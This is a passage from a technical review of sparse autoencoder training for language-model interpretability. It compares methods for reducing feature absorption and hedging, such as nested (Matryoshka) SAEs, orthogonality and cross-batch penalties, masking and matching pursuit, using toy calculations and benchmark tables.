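A single number may not describe how many features are active in a real network. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) estimated the intrinsic dimension of activations at each position in a text, which is roughly the number of independent ways they vary there. This dimension increased steadily through the text in two language models. Later tokens may therefore need more active latents than earlier ones, but SAE training treats the number of active latents as having the same distribution at every position.

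An average number of active latents can be correct even if the number of active features varies between inputs. It also varied in the toy models, and BatchTopK still recovered the features because it could give more latents to inputs with more active features. Variation is a stronger objection to TopK, which gives every input the same number of latents. Lubana and colleagues prove that if this number is no larger than the local dimension of the activations, an accurate SAE must use different sets of latents for some activations that are close together.

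Some newer methods set the number of active latents separately for each input. *AdaptiveK* (2025) estimates the complexity of the text with a linear probe and allows more active latents for complex texts. *SoftSAE* (Stępień, Mazur and colleagues, 2026) trains a small network to estimate the number. No one can check these estimates against the true number of active features in a language model.

The right sparsity may also differ between latents. At an L0 of 750 on layer 12 of Gemma, most decoder projections onto arbitrary inputs were even closer to zero than at an L0 of 200, which suggests less mixing, but a separate group of projections was unusually large. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that 750 is too high for some latents and too low for others, because BatchTopK applies one threshold to all of them. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent, which may explain why it works better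 at a high L0.

Weak features also make it harder to define the right L0. In the comments on *l0 is not a neutral hyperparameter*, a reader asks about a network with almost infinitely many features, most of them rare or unimportant. The reply is that we can still hope that only a few are active on any given input. But if the strengths of the active features tail off gradually, their number depends on how weak a feature can be and still count. We could then say that an L0 of 10 is far too low, even though no exact value is right.

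### Setting width and L0 together

The best L0 also depends on the width. In the toy model with 50 features, it was 11 for an SAE with 50 latents but 7.6 for one with 25. Doubling the width without raising L0 may therefore leave L0 too low. Experiments that compare widths at a fixed L0 cannot separate the effect of an L0 that is too low from the effect of width itself, and the low L0 may contribute to the rise in absorption in wider SAEs.

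Chanin and colleagues found that hedging degree changes little with L0, but this metric can miss the interaction. The extended copy of the SAE has more latents but the same L0, so mixing caused by a low L0 can remain in both copies.

In the toy model with 50 features, setting both width and L0 correctly was enough to recover every feature. But that model wasn't a test of absorption, because its features had only random correlations. The post with the 20-feature model varied feature strengths to prevent absorption. With enough latents and a high enough L0 to represent every feature, absorption would not have lowered a BatchTopK SAE's loss anyway.

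Too much width also causes errors in toy models. According to a reply in the comments on *l0 is not a neutral hyperparameter*, when SAEs had more latents than there were features, they learned duplicates, left latents unused, or learned combinations such as "red triangle" in addition to "red" and "triangle".

Hedging probably persists at every practical SAE width in a language model. Even with a well-chosen L0, absorption can free latents to reduce the remaining reconstruction error.

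## Training nested dictionaries

A narrow SAE tends to keep its general latents intact but lacks specific ones, while a wide SAE has both kinds and more absorption. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, try to get the benefits of both by training narrow dictionaries inside a wide one. A nested SAE, also called a Matryoshka SAE after the Russian dolls, has a single list of latents. Its loss adds up the errors of several reconstructions, each of which uses only the first part of the list:

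$$\mathcal L = \sum_{m \in \mathcal M} \left( \lVert a - \hat a_m \rVert_2^2 + \lambda S_m \right).$$

Here $\mathcal M$ is a set of sizes, and $\hat a_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents and the decoder bias. $S_m$ is the sparsity penalty on those latents, and BatchTopK versions omit this penalty. If the sizes are 2,048 and 65,536, for example, latent 100 contributes to both reconstructions, while latent 50,000 contributes only to the one that uses all 65,536 latents.

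### The cost of a gap in the parent's latent

The two-feature family from the absorption proof shows how this changes the outcome. Suppose the inner level contains only the parent's latent and the outer level contains both. When both features are present, the parent's latent fires at $1-\delta$, where $\delta$ is the degree of absorption. The outer reconstruction is still perfect, but the inner one is $(1-\delta) f_1$ instead of $f_1 + f_2$, which leaves a squared error of $1 + \delta^2$. The 1 is unavoidable because the inner level has no latent for the child. The $\delta^2$ arises because the parent's latent fires below 1 and the child's latent is not there to make up the difference.

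If the child occurs on 5% of inputs, full absorption raises the average inner error from 0.05 to 0.10. Absorption still lowers the L1 penalty, now at both levels, so the terms of the loss that depend on $\delta$ are

$$p_{11}\left(\delta^2 - 2\lambda\delta\right),$$

which is smallest at $\delta = \lambda$. With a penalty weight of 0.05, the parent's latent would fire at 0.95 when the child is present. In an ordinary SAE, the same penalty would silence it completely.

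In a nested BatchTopK SAE, silencing the parent's latent adds a squared error of about 1 at every level that includes the parent's latent but not the child's. Absorption is worthwhile only if the place this frees in the budget of active latents reduces squared error by more than that.

The protection works only between levels. If parent and child are both among the first 2,048 latents, every reconstruction that includes one also includes the other, so nothing discourages absorption. More levels should therefore help. When Bussmann and colleagues compared different numbers of levels, absorption fell between three levels and five, and fell slightly further with ten. But ten levels made the reconstructions and the automated interpretability scores much worse.

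### Tests on synthetic data and language models

Bussmann and colleagues first built a tree of 20 synthetic features in which a child could occur only with its parent. In an ordinary SAE with 20 latents, the parents' latents did not fire when a child was present. In a nested SAE of the same size, they did fire, and each decoder direction closely matched one feature. The nested SAE drew ten random dictionary sizes for each batch. On Gemma-2-2B, random sizes performed about as well as fixed ones but did slightly worse at probing, so the main experiments used fixed sizes.

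A small model trained on children's stories gave a more natural example. An SAE with 300 latents had one for female words, including "she", "girl" and the name "Lily". In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own latent. A nested SAE with 25,000 latents had both a latent for "Lily" and one for female names that still fired on "Lily".

For the main comparison, Bussmann and colleagues trained SAEs with 65,536 latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, using 500 million tokens. The nested SAEs had levels of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536 latents. The results at an L0 of 40 were:

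| | Nested SAE | BatchTopK SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Average number of latents per first letter | 1 | 3 |
| Variance explained | 70% | 72% |

Both SAEs have the same L0 and width, so chance overlap with the probe direction is unlikely to explain a tenfold difference in absorption. Less selective latents could also lower the absorption rate, but we would expect them to do worse as single-latent classifiers. On 35 such tasks, nested SAEs beat BatchTopK SAEs at every L0 tested.

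We would expect the small loss in reconstruction if absorption helps an SAE use its budget efficiently. Bussmann and colleagues also ran the language model on the reconstructed activations and found that, despite this loss, its predictions at higher L0 values were about as good with the nested SAE as with the ordinary one. Training the nested SAEs took about 50% longer.

On models trained to play chess and Othello, where the board state provides known features, nested SAEs did about as well as other SAEs at a low L0 and somewhat worse at a high one. Bussmann and colleagues suggest that a high L0 is a poor fit for the chess model because its activations have only 512 dimensions.

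### Comparison across training methods

Karvonen and colleagues compared nested SAEs with six other kinds. At L0 values between 40 and 200, nested SAEs scored best on five of the benchmark's eight metrics. Two of these were absorption and probing with a single latent. The other three test whether an SAE keeps concepts apart:

- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a classifier trained on data in which two properties, such as profession and gender, always go together. It measures how much better the classifier identifies profession after researchers zero a few gender-related latents.
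- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) measures whether zeroing the latents for one class harms the classifier for that class without harming the others.
- RAVEL tests whether editing latents can change one fact about something, such as the country Paris is in, without changing another, such as the language spoken there.

Nested SAEs ranked only fifth of seven on reconstruction at L0 values below 100, so a comparison of reconstruction alone would not have shown their advantages. They were the only kind whose SCR scores generally improved with width. Above an L0 of 200 they often lost their lead, and their advantage on SCR did not appear in Pythia-160M.

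This benchmark doesn't independently replicate the results from Bussmann and colleagues, because the two papers share two authors and the earlier comparison used the benchmark's tests and baseline SAEs. The most favorable results also come from one layer of one model.

### Hedging in the inner levels

In their paper on hedging, Chanin and colleagues argue that nested SAEs reduce absorption but increase hedging, because each inner level is a narrow SAE. In the two-feature example, the inner level can reduce its error by mixing some of the child into the parent's latent. The outer level partly counteracts this, because the added child direction causes error at both levels whenever the parent occurs alone.

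Because hedging adds some of the child to the parent's encoder and absorption subtracts some, Chanin and colleagues balance the two by giving each level its own weight:

$$\mathcal L = \sum_{m \in \mathcal M} \beta_m \left( \lVert a - \hat a_m \rVert_2^2 + \lambda S_m \right).$$

Setting every weight to 1 gives the original nested loss, and setting every weight except the outermost to 0 gives the loss of an ordinary SAE.

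The test used four orthogonal features. The parent occurred on 25% of inputs, and each of its three children occurred on 15% of those inputs. The SAE had four latents, and the inner level contained only the first. Training started from the correct solution, so any error came from the loss. When only the inner level shaped the first latent, its encoder gained a positive amount of each child. With an inner weight of 0, it gained negative amounts. At a weight of 0.25, the two effects roughly cancelled, and the SAE was nearly perfect.

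### How the weight shifts the balance

A simplified calculation, which is not in the paper, shows where the balance comes from. Consider one parent and one child, with an inner weight of $\beta$ and an outer weight of 1. Let the parent's latent have the encoder direction $f_1 + s f_2$ and the decoder direction $f_1 + t f_2$. When both features are present, the child's latent supplies whatever the outer reconstruction still lacks. If $q$ is the share of the parent's inputs that contain the child, then for small $s$ the loss is smallest near

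$$t = \frac{\beta q}{(1+\beta)(1-q) + \beta q}, \qquad s = t(1-t) - \frac{\lambda}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{\beta}\right).$$

In the formula for $s$, hedging contributes the positive term $t(1-t)$, and absorption contributes the negative term containing $\lambda$. Raising $\beta$ strengthens hedging and weakens absorption.

For the toy model, $q = 0.15$ and $\beta = 0.25$ give $t = 0.034$. The two terms in $s$ then cancel if $\lambda$ is about 0.013. A stronger penalty would require a higher $\beta$, so a $\beta$ that works for one SAE may not work for another with a different L0.

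The parent's decoder still contains about 3% of the child when the encoder is exactly right. Absorption doesn't change the parent's decoder, so it adds no negative component there to offset the hedging. The error is small enough to call "nearly perfect", but it grows with $q$.

### Children with different frequencies

In practice, child features of the same parent differ widely in frequency. Chanin and colleagues repeated the toy experiment with children that occurred on 2%, 20% and 50% of the parent's inputs. The best single weight they found was about 0.17, which left slight absorption of the rarest child and slight hedging of the most common one.

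The formula gives the same pattern. The following values treat each child separately and use $\beta = 0.17$ and $\lambda = 0.01$, chosen so that the middle child balances:

| Child's share of the parent's inputs | Amount from hedging | Amount from absorption | Total in the parent's encoder | Weight needed for balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.003 | −0.034 | −0.031 | 1.0 |
| 20% | 0.034 | −0.034 | 0 | 0.17 |
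| 50% | 0.111 | −0.034 | 0.077 | 0.08 |

Absorption contributes the same amount for every child, but hedging contributes more for more frequent children, so no single weight can balance the two effects for all three children. A latent for "starts with S" has thousands of children, from very common words to very rare ones. Chanin and colleagues suggest learning a separate weight for each latent, but even then all the children of a given parent would share one weight.

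Balancing also can't cancel hedging between features that are correlated but aren't parent and child. The inner level can mix these features too, but there is no absorption to offset the mixing, so a lower inner weight only reduces it.

In a balanced SAE, the sparsity constraint still favors silencing the parent's latent, which causes absorption, and the inner level still has too few latents, which causes hedging. The encoder is correct only where the two effects cancel, and changing the training text, the penalty or the level sizes can shift that point. Giving the inner level enough latents for every feature would remove the cause of its hedging but make it wide enough for absorption.

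### Balanced SAEs on Gemma-2-2B

Chanin and colleagues then trained balanced SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B with BatchTopK, an L0 of 40 and 500 million tokens. They fixed the outermost weight at 1 and multiplied by a constant for each step inward. A multiplier of 0.75 gives these weights:

| Latents in the level | 32,768 | 8,192 | 2,048 | 512 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 1 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.32 |

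The outermost level then accounts for 33% of the total weight, compared with 20% in an ordinary nested SAE. Chanin and colleagues trained ten SAEs with different random seeds for each multiplier, so small differences between settings are easier to trust.

A multiplier of around 0.75 gave better results than 0 or 1 on TPP, probing and the number of latents into which a first letter split, and absorption was still low. SCR scores, however, were better at higher multipliers. SCR and TPP are supposed to measure the same ability to separate concepts, and Chanin and colleagues say they do not fully understand why the two metrics give different results.

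Because of this disagreement, someone who cares most about probing would choose lower inner weights than someone who relies on SCR. Bussmann and colleagues had also tried reducing the inner weights, in an SAE with three levels weighted 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. It affected the language model's predictions about as much as a BatchTopK SAE did, but its absorption and SCR scores were worse, and they recommended equal weights. Their recommendation is partly consistent with the later experiments, in which SCR also favored heavier inner levels.

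None of these metrics measures hedging directly. We would expect the improvements at 0.75 if the inner levels hedged less, but they could have another cause. The innermost level here has only 128 latents, compared with 2,048 in the SAEs that Bussmann and colleagues trained. Such a narrow level should hedge more, so lowering its weight may help more here than in an SAE with a wider innermost level.

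### Keeping a fixed core of latents

*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) keeps the nested loss but carries selected latents over from one SAE to the next. Martin-Linares and Ling begin with a trained nested SAE on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and score each latent in its innermost level. A latent's score on a token is the absolute value of its activation times the gradient of the language model's prediction loss along the latent's decoder direction, which estimates how much the latent affects the model's prediction. For each latent, they take a high percentile of these scores across tokens, then keep the smallest set of latents that accounts for 90% of the total.

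Martin-Linares and Ling freeze the encoder directions of this set as the core of a new SAE, reset everything else, including the decoder, and train again. They ran seven rounds, and 197 latents were in the core in both of the last two. They then used the encoder directions of these 197 latents to train new SAEs with 65,000 latents at several L0 values.

The core contributes to every level's reconstruction. As a check, Martin-Linares and Ling trained an SAE with a core of random directions. These directions almost stopped firing during training, whereas the selected core stayed active. The selected directions are therefore useful for reconstruction, but this alone doesn't show that they match the network's features.

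The new SAEs improved on ordinary nested SAEs most clearly in absorption and RAVEL. Their automated interpretability scores dropped sharply at the lowest L0 values.

The main version exempts the core from the sparsity budget. This alone removes one reason for absorption, because silencing a core latent no longer frees a place for another. The exemption also makes the number of active latents higher than the nominal L0. Martin-Linares and Ling therefore trained a version in which the core counts towards the budget and report similar overall trends, which suggests that the exemption does not account for the whole improvement. Freezing the encoder directions may also help, because a frozen direction cannot gain a negative component along a child's direction during later training.

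Freezing also preserves existing errors. If a core latent's encoder contained part of a correlated feature when Martin-Linares and Ling selected the latent, the new SAE cannot remove that part. They did not measure hedging, so we don't know how much of it the core carries over.

### Nested training in Gemma Scope 2

Gemma Scope 2, a large public release that Google DeepMind (2025) announced in December 2025, also uses nested training. It succeeds the collection in which Chanin and colleagues first measured absorption. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes SAEs for every layer of five Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The widest SAEs have about a million latents. All the SAEs use JumpReLU, with a penalty that steers L0 towards a chosen target.

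Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* says that training for the new SAEs used "a version of Matryoshka loss" because earlier work had found that it reduces absorption. The post gives no absorption scores for these SAEs and does not mention hedging. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) describes them as JumpReLU SAEs with an additional Matryoshka loss.

Google DeepMind recommends the SAEs with 262,000 latents and an L0 between 30 and 60 for most people who want to find latents related to a model's behavior. In ordinary SAEs, a large width and a low L0 both increase absorption, so these SAEs depend heavily on the nested loss to prevent it. Their L0 is also far below the correct L0 of about 200 that *Sparse but Wrong* estimated for a layer of Gemma-2-2B, although that estimate may not apply to Gemma 3 or to nested SAEs. The scores from Gemma-2-2B are a reason to expect less absorption in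 Gemma Scope 2 than in its predecessor, but anyone who treats an inactive latent as evidence that a feature is absent still needs to test that latent.

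## Other changes to the training objective

The nested loss penalizes absorption because the inner levels have to reconstruct the input without the children's latents. Other methods address different conditions for absorption, such as the mismatch between encoder and decoder or the overlap between decoder directions.

### Tied encoder and decoder weights

An SAE with tied weights uses the same direction for each latent's encoder and decoder, so the two cannot differ in the way that absorption requires in the proof. If a tied child latent adds some of the parent direction to the output, it also responds to that direction, so it fires on inputs that contain only the parent.

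In the data from the absorption proof, the parent occurs alone on 20% of inputs and with the child on 5%. The nearest tied equivalent of full absorption rotates both latents by 45 degrees, to $(f_1 - f_2)/\sqrt 2$ and $(f_1 + f_2)/\sqrt 2$. The first latent is inactive when both features are present, and reconstruction is still perfect. But the parent alone activates both latents at 0.71, so the average L1 penalty is 0.354 before weighting, compared with 0.30 for the faithful pair.

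Toy experiments agree with this calculation. An L1 SAE with tied weights recovered all four features in the toy model where an untied SAE had learned absorption. It also recovered ten features packed into nine dimensions, with cosine similarities of about ±0.1, but its reconstructions were no longer exact. An untied encoder can cancel interference from neighboring features by tilting away from them, but tilting a tied encoder also changes what the latent adds to the output.

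In both toy models, the child was present on only a fifth of the parent's inputs. If the parent instead occurs alone on 10% of inputs and with the child on 15%, the faithful pair's penalty is 0.40, while the rotated pair's stays at 0.354. The rotated pair has the lower penalty whenever the child is present on more than about 41% of the parent's inputs. Training might stay near the faithful pair anyway, because the penalty rises before it falls between the two pairs, but the toy experiments don't cover this case.

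Tying the encoder and decoder doesn't rule out absorption when TopK fixes the number of active latents. Suppose only one latent can be active per input, and the tied directions are $f_1$ for the parent's latent and $(f_1 + f_2)/\sqrt 2$ for the child's. When both features are present, the latents score 1 and 1.41, so TopK keeps the child's latent, which reconstructs the input exactly. When the parent is present alone, they score 1 and 0.71, so TopK keeps the parent's latent. This is full absorption, even though the encoder and decoder use the same directions. With a larger budget, the parent's latent stays off only if enough other latents outscore it, so tying may still reduce absorption but isn't guaranteed to.

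A softer version would only encourage the two directions to agree, which should harm reconstruction less. They would have to agree closely, though. In the family of SAEs from the proof, an encoder–decoder similarity of 0.94 corresponds to a $\delta$ of 0.36, so the parent's latent loses over a third of its activation when the child is present. *HiPACE* reports the same median similarity, 0.94, for latents in an SAE on Pythia-160M.

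Some other constraints on the weights do not remove the advantage of absorption. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) adds a penalty that pushes each latent's encoder direction to be orthogonal to every other latent's decoder direction. The absorbed dictionary already meets this condition. The parent's encoder is $f_1 - \delta f_2$ and the child's decoder is $f_2 + \delta f_1$, so their inner product is $\delta - \delta = 0$, and the child's encoder is also orthogonal to the parent's decoder. Any protection against absorption has to come from another part of the loss. The loss also penalizes the reconstruction error of the top-level latents alone, much as a nested SAE does.

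*Aligned Training* (2026) starts from a loss that multiplies each activation by the length of its decoder direction before adding it to the L1 penalty. The penalty is then the same as if every decoder direction were fixed at length one, so full absorption still lowers it.

Tying the weights does not reduce hedging. The single latent in the earlier calculation had tied weights, and it still mixed in about a quarter of a child feature that had no latent of its own.

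### Keeping decoder directions apart

When a child's latent fully absorbs a parent of equal strength, the two decoder directions have a cosine similarity of 0.71, compared with 0 in the faithful dictionary. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025), in *OrtSAE*, penalize this overlap. For $m$ latents with decoder directions $d_i$, their added term is

$$\mathcal L_{\text{orth}} = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \Big( \max_{j \neq i} \cos(d_i, d_j) \Big)^2.$$

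Comparing every pair among 65,536 latents would be slow, so at each training step Korznikov and colleagues randomly divide the latents into eight groups and look for each latent's nearest neighbor only within its group. They add the term, with a weight of 0.25, to a BatchTopK loss.

On layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, at an L0 of 70, the penalty lowered the absorption rate by 0.17, or 65%, and brought it close to that of a nested SAE. Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on layer 20 of two models at the same L0:

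| | Absorption, Gemma-2-2B | Variance explained, Gemma-2-2B | Absorption, Llama-3-8B | Variance explained, Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.220 | 84.3% | 0.148 | 76.9% |
| OrtSAE | 0.095 | 83.6% | 0.070 | 76.2% |
| Nested | 0.015 | 81.1% | 0.022 | 72.2% |

The penalty removes more than half of the absorption and lowers explained variance by less than one percentage point. Nested SAEs remove far more absorption on this layer but lower explained variance by three to five points. They also had higher scores for removing spurious correlations.

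The strength of the child feature may explain why so much absorption remains. The "short" latent in Gemma-2-2B fired so strongly that a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the letter's probe was enough for absorption. That is barely above 0.11, the average latent's similarity with its nearest neighbor in the OrtSAE on layer 20 of Gemma. Because the penalty squares the similarity, a latent like "short" would contribute about 0.014, compared with 0.5 in the toy example.

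In one example, the penalty does seem to have undone absorption. Korznikov and colleagues took a BatchTopK latent that fires only on "Queen" and found that its decoder direction was close to a sum of two OrtSAE directions, one from a latent for "Queen" and the other from a latent for titles and royalty. They searched for latents that decompose this well, so the example shows that the penalty can have this effect but not how often it does.

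The penalty discourages all overlap between latents, including overlap that exists between the network's own features. Suppose two features have a cosine similarity of 0.3. If the SAE learns the first correctly but pushes the second latent to a right angle with the first, an input with only the second feature needs both latents, at activations of 0.30 and 0.95. The first latent then fires although its feature is absent, so a penalty meant to prevent missed detections causes a false detection.

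Two papers give reasons to expect such overlap. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) reports that nonlinear autoencoders trained on correlated synthetic features can arrange them so that interference helps reconstruction. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025) draws on evidence from language models that a parent feature's direction is orthogonal to its children's, while features at the same level of a hierarchy overlap. If that is right, the penalty is appropriate for "dog" and "poodle" but wrongly separates "poodle" and "beagle".

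Korznikov and colleagues describe hedging as a weakness of nested SAEs but did not test their own SAEs for it. The penalty has little effect on hedging, because when a latent mixes in another feature, that feature has no latent of its own to overlap with.

### A penalty across inputs

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *C²R* that absorption stems from objectives that assess each input separately. Their proof that an L1 penalty and TopK both favor absorption uses much the same reasoning as Chanin and colleagues' work.

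Their remedy measures activity across a batch. They treat one latent's activations over the whole batch as a vector, do the same for a second latent, and add the lengths of the two vectors. In a batch of 1,000 inputs with the frequencies from the proof, the parent occurs alone 200 times and with the child 50 times. With decoders of length one, the totals are:

| | Faithful | Fully absorbed |
|---|---|---|
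| Sum of all activations (L1) | 300 | 271 |
| Sum of the two vector lengths | 22.9 | 24.1 |

Full absorption lowers the first total but raises the second. The parent is common, so its vector is long, and absorption shortens it by less than it lengthens the child's vector.

Applied to every pair of latents, this penalty would push unrelated features to merge. Jin and colleagues therefore apply it only to each latent and its nearest neighbor, and weight it by how similar their decoder directions are:

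$$\mathcal L_{\text{C²R}} = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \rho_i^2 \left( \lVert Z_i \rVert_2 + \lVert Z_{j(i)} \rVert_2 \right).$$

Here $Z_i$ is the vector of latent $i$'s activations over the batch, $j(i)$ is the latent with the most similar decoder direction, and $\rho_i$ is their cosine similarity, or zero if that is negative.

The theoretical guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because the sum of lengths isn't lowest at the faithful dictionary. In the example, its minimum is 22.4, reached when the parent's latent fires at two thirds of its proper strength. Jin and colleagues prove that the sum rises with absorption only above a threshold, which is one third here, and they argue that realistic thresholds are close to zero. Their evidence includes a toy model in which the parent occurs on 25% of inputs and the child on 5%, but this example has the same frequencies and a threshold of one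 third.

Their measurements on trained SAEs are more favorable. For the median pair of latents involved in absorption, the threshold is about 0.10, and 88.1% of pairs were above their threshold. For those pairs, the sum of lengths favors less absorption, but only until they reach the threshold.

The remaining effect must come from the weight $\rho_i^2$, which falls to zero when the two decoder directions are orthogonal. Near the faithful dictionary, the complete term acts much like the penalty in *OrtSAE*, except that it penalizes latents more strongly the more active they are. Jin and colleagues see this as a benefit for rare latents, which a uniform penalty could push away from good directions before they have settled. In their comparison, 4.6% of latents never fired in an OrtSAE, compared with 0.9% with their method and 0.06% in a BatchTopK SAE.

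Jin and colleagues trained SAEs with 65,536 latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with five random seeds per method and an L0 of 100. Their KL score is 1 when the language model's predictions from reconstructed activations match its original ones:

| | Absorption, with 95% interval | KL score |
|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.191 ± 0.024 | 0.962 |
| OrtSAE | 0.082 ± 0.020 | 0.962 |
| C²R | 0.066 ± 0.019 | 0.963 |
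| Nested | 0.036 ± 0.007 | 0.960 |

C²R clearly improves on BatchTopK, but its interval overlaps OrtSAE's. Nested SAEs had the least absorption. Jin and colleagues discount this result because nested SAEs reconstruct less well, though the difference in KL score is only 0.003. On layer 20 of the same model, the two methods had the same KL score, and the nested SAE again had slightly less absorption.

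The nested result also counts against their diagnosis that the root cause of absorption is a loss that assesses each input separately. A nested loss does this too, yet it reduces absorption more than the penalty across inputs does. Absorption occurs because ordinary objectives reward an SAE for leaving the parent's latent off, and one can remove that reward with or without comparing inputs.

The results on larger models vary. On Llama-3-8B, absorption fell from 0.147 to 0.041, compared with 0.035 for a nested SAE. On Qwen3-8B, it fell from 0.0074 to 0.0018. This was the lowest of the four methods, but the baseline was already below 1%, so there was little to improve.

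C²R also did well on composition, which Jin and colleagues and *Tree SAE* both measure as the average similarity between each latent and its nearest neighbor. Since C²R and the *OrtSAE* penalty both reduce that similarity directly, a low value mostly confirms that the penalty worked as designed. Better scores on spurious correlation removal, 0.105 compared with 0.035 for BatchTopK, are more independent evidence.

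Jin and colleagues acknowledge that their term may suppress distinct features whose directions are moderately aligned. They did not measure hedging. Like the orthogonality penalty, their term affects only latents that have similar directions, and a missing feature has no latent of its own.

### Breaking up co-occurrence in the text

Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Robustness in Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*, leave the loss unchanged and alter the data. They replace each token with "..." with probability 0.3 before the language model reads the text, then train the SAE on the resulting activations. They expect the altered context to weaken the links between features that usually occur together, making the SAE less likely to merge them.

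They tested this on nested BatchTopK SAEs with 4,096 latents, on layer 8 of Pythia-160M and layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Their score is higher when absorption is lower, so the following table subtracts it from 100%:

| | L0 of 20 | L0 of 40 | L0 of 80 | L0 of 160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, no masking | 13.9% | 8.4% | 5.4% | 2.6% |
| Pythia-160M, masking | 11.5% | 6.6% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B, no masking | 9.2% | 2.6% | 1.0% | 0.8% |
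| Gemma-2-2B, masking | 5.4% | 1.2% | 2.7% | 1.0% |

Masking helped at every L0 on Pythia but only at the two lower values on Gemma. Explained variance rose or fell by about one percentage point or less. On Pythia, a masking probability of 0.5 reduced absorption further, to 10.4% at an L0 of 20, but lowered explained variance from 72.2% to 69.5%. Classifiers trained on the latents also transferred slightly better to unfamiliar data, by 1.5% on Pythia and 2.4% on Gemma.

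It is not obvious why masking should help with first letters. If the token "short" is kept, both "short" and "starts with S" are present, and if "..." replaces it, both are absent. The child still never occurs without the parent, and masking makes the parent alone rarer by the same proportion as the two together. According to the proof, full absorption is therefore as attractive as before.

The explanation by Narayanaswamy and colleagues is a better fit for features that depend on context, which first-letter scores don't test. For example, "legal text" is a plausible parent of "plaintiff", and masking the surrounding words could leave the model with less evidence that a text is legal. The parent's strength would then vary more, and in the toy models such variation makes absorption partial.

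Narayanaswamy and colleagues claim improvements "across SAE architectures", but their experiments use only nested BatchTopK SAEs. They also did not measure hedging, although narrow SAEs like theirs are especially prone to it. Masking might reduce hedging too if it weakens the correlations between features.

### The effect of training on less data

Masking may also help for a duller reason. When 30% of the tokens are "...", the SAE sees fewer examples of each word and has less opportunity to learn the word latents that absorb first letters. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), BatchTopK SAEs with about 65,000 latents on Qwen3-8B had less absorption when they trained on less data. These results are for an L0 of about 86, with random selections of text for the three smaller budgets:

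| Training tokens | Absorption | Loss recovered | Spurious correlation removal | Targeted probe perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 0.026 | 0.984 | 0.282 | 0.303 |
| 25 million | 0.049 | 0.986 | 0.264 | 0.303 |
| 50 million | 0.056 | 0.986 | 0.258 | 0.289 |
| 500 million | 0.120 | 0.989 | 0.180 | 0.247 |

Loss recovered measures how well the language model predicts text from the reconstructed activations, with 1 meaning no loss in performance. Cutting the data by a factor of 100 reduced absorption by almost 80% and lowered loss recovered by 0.005. It also improved scores on both tests of how well the SAE keeps concepts apart. The new objectives produce much the same pattern.

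The trend makes sense if absorption takes a long time to develop. In the proof, the slope towards absorption is proportional to how often the child occurs, so a latent for a rare word would need many training tokens to absorb the word's first-letter feature, and a short run may end before that happens.

The other methods may do more than slow training down. Jin and colleagues also trained their SAEs on a billion tokens, twice the usual amount, and absorption was still 0.065 with C²R, compared with 0.215 for BatchTopK. But a new objective can easily delay the learning of specific latents, so a fair test would track absorption throughout training. Narayanaswamy and colleagues compared SAEs after the same number of tokens, which can't show whether absorption fell only because training was slower.

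Absolute absorption rates also differ between papers. Jin and colleagues report 0.007 for a BatchTopK SAE on Qwen3-8B, far below the 0.120 in the table. The two measurements probably use different layers or versions of the score, so only comparisons within a paper are informative.

### Choosing latents one at a time

An ordinary encoder computes every latent's activation directly from the input. Costa and colleagues replace it with matching pursuit, an older algorithm from signal processing that picks latents in sequence:

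1. Start with the activation, minus a constant offset, as the residual.
2. Find the latent whose decoder direction has the largest inner product with the residual.
3. Use that inner product as the latent's activation, and subtract its contribution from the residual.
4. Repeat for a fixed number of steps.

After each step, the residual is orthogonal to the direction just chosen. Suppose an input has both features and the parent's latent is chosen first. It removes $f_1$ and leaves exactly $f_2$, so training pulls the next latent towards the child alone. The parent's latent doesn't need an encoder that subtracts the child. Siblings can still overlap, because the method doesn't push the whole dictionary towards orthogonality.

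Costa and colleagues tested this on a synthetic tree of 20 features, with 11 parents, three of which had three children each. Ordinary L1 and BatchTopK SAEs showed absorption. Nested SAEs separated parents from children but gave siblings a spurious negative similarity. The matching-pursuit SAE alone recovered both the hierarchy and the overlap between siblings, but only when that overlap was low to moderate. The tree lacks the correlations between unrelated features that *SynthSAEBench* can add to a hierarchy.

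However, the order of selection isn't guaranteed to prevent absorption. In the absorbed dictionary from the tied example, the parent's latent is $f_1$ and the child's is $(f_1 + f_2)/\sqrt 2$. On an input with both features, matching pursuit picks the child's latent first because its inner product with the input is larger. This leaves nothing for the parent's latent to reconstruct, so the absorbed dictionary needs one step where the faithful one needs two. If there are enough steps for every feature, the loss doesn't favor either dictionary. If there are too few, as is probably the case for a language model, absorption frees a step to reconstruct something else.

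Hedging also occurs with matching pursuit. With a single latent and no offset, one step of matching pursuit performs the same calculation as the tied latent in the hedging example, so the latent would mix in the same 0.24 of the missing child feature.

In experiments on four vision models, the matching-pursuit SAEs reconstructed activations better than other SAEs at the same sparsity. Their latents overlapped more across the whole dictionary, but those active on the same input overlapped less. Each additional step can only reduce the error, so a user can also change the number of active latents after training. None of these results measures absorption in a language model, and Costa and colleagues say they designed the method to study hierarchical features, not as a superior SAE. They also caution that it may work poorly for features without a hierarchy.

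### Measured effects and untested errors

None of these methods provides latents for missing features, and none of the main experiments measured hedging.

| Method | Error targeted | Measured effect | Untested error |
|---|---|---|---|
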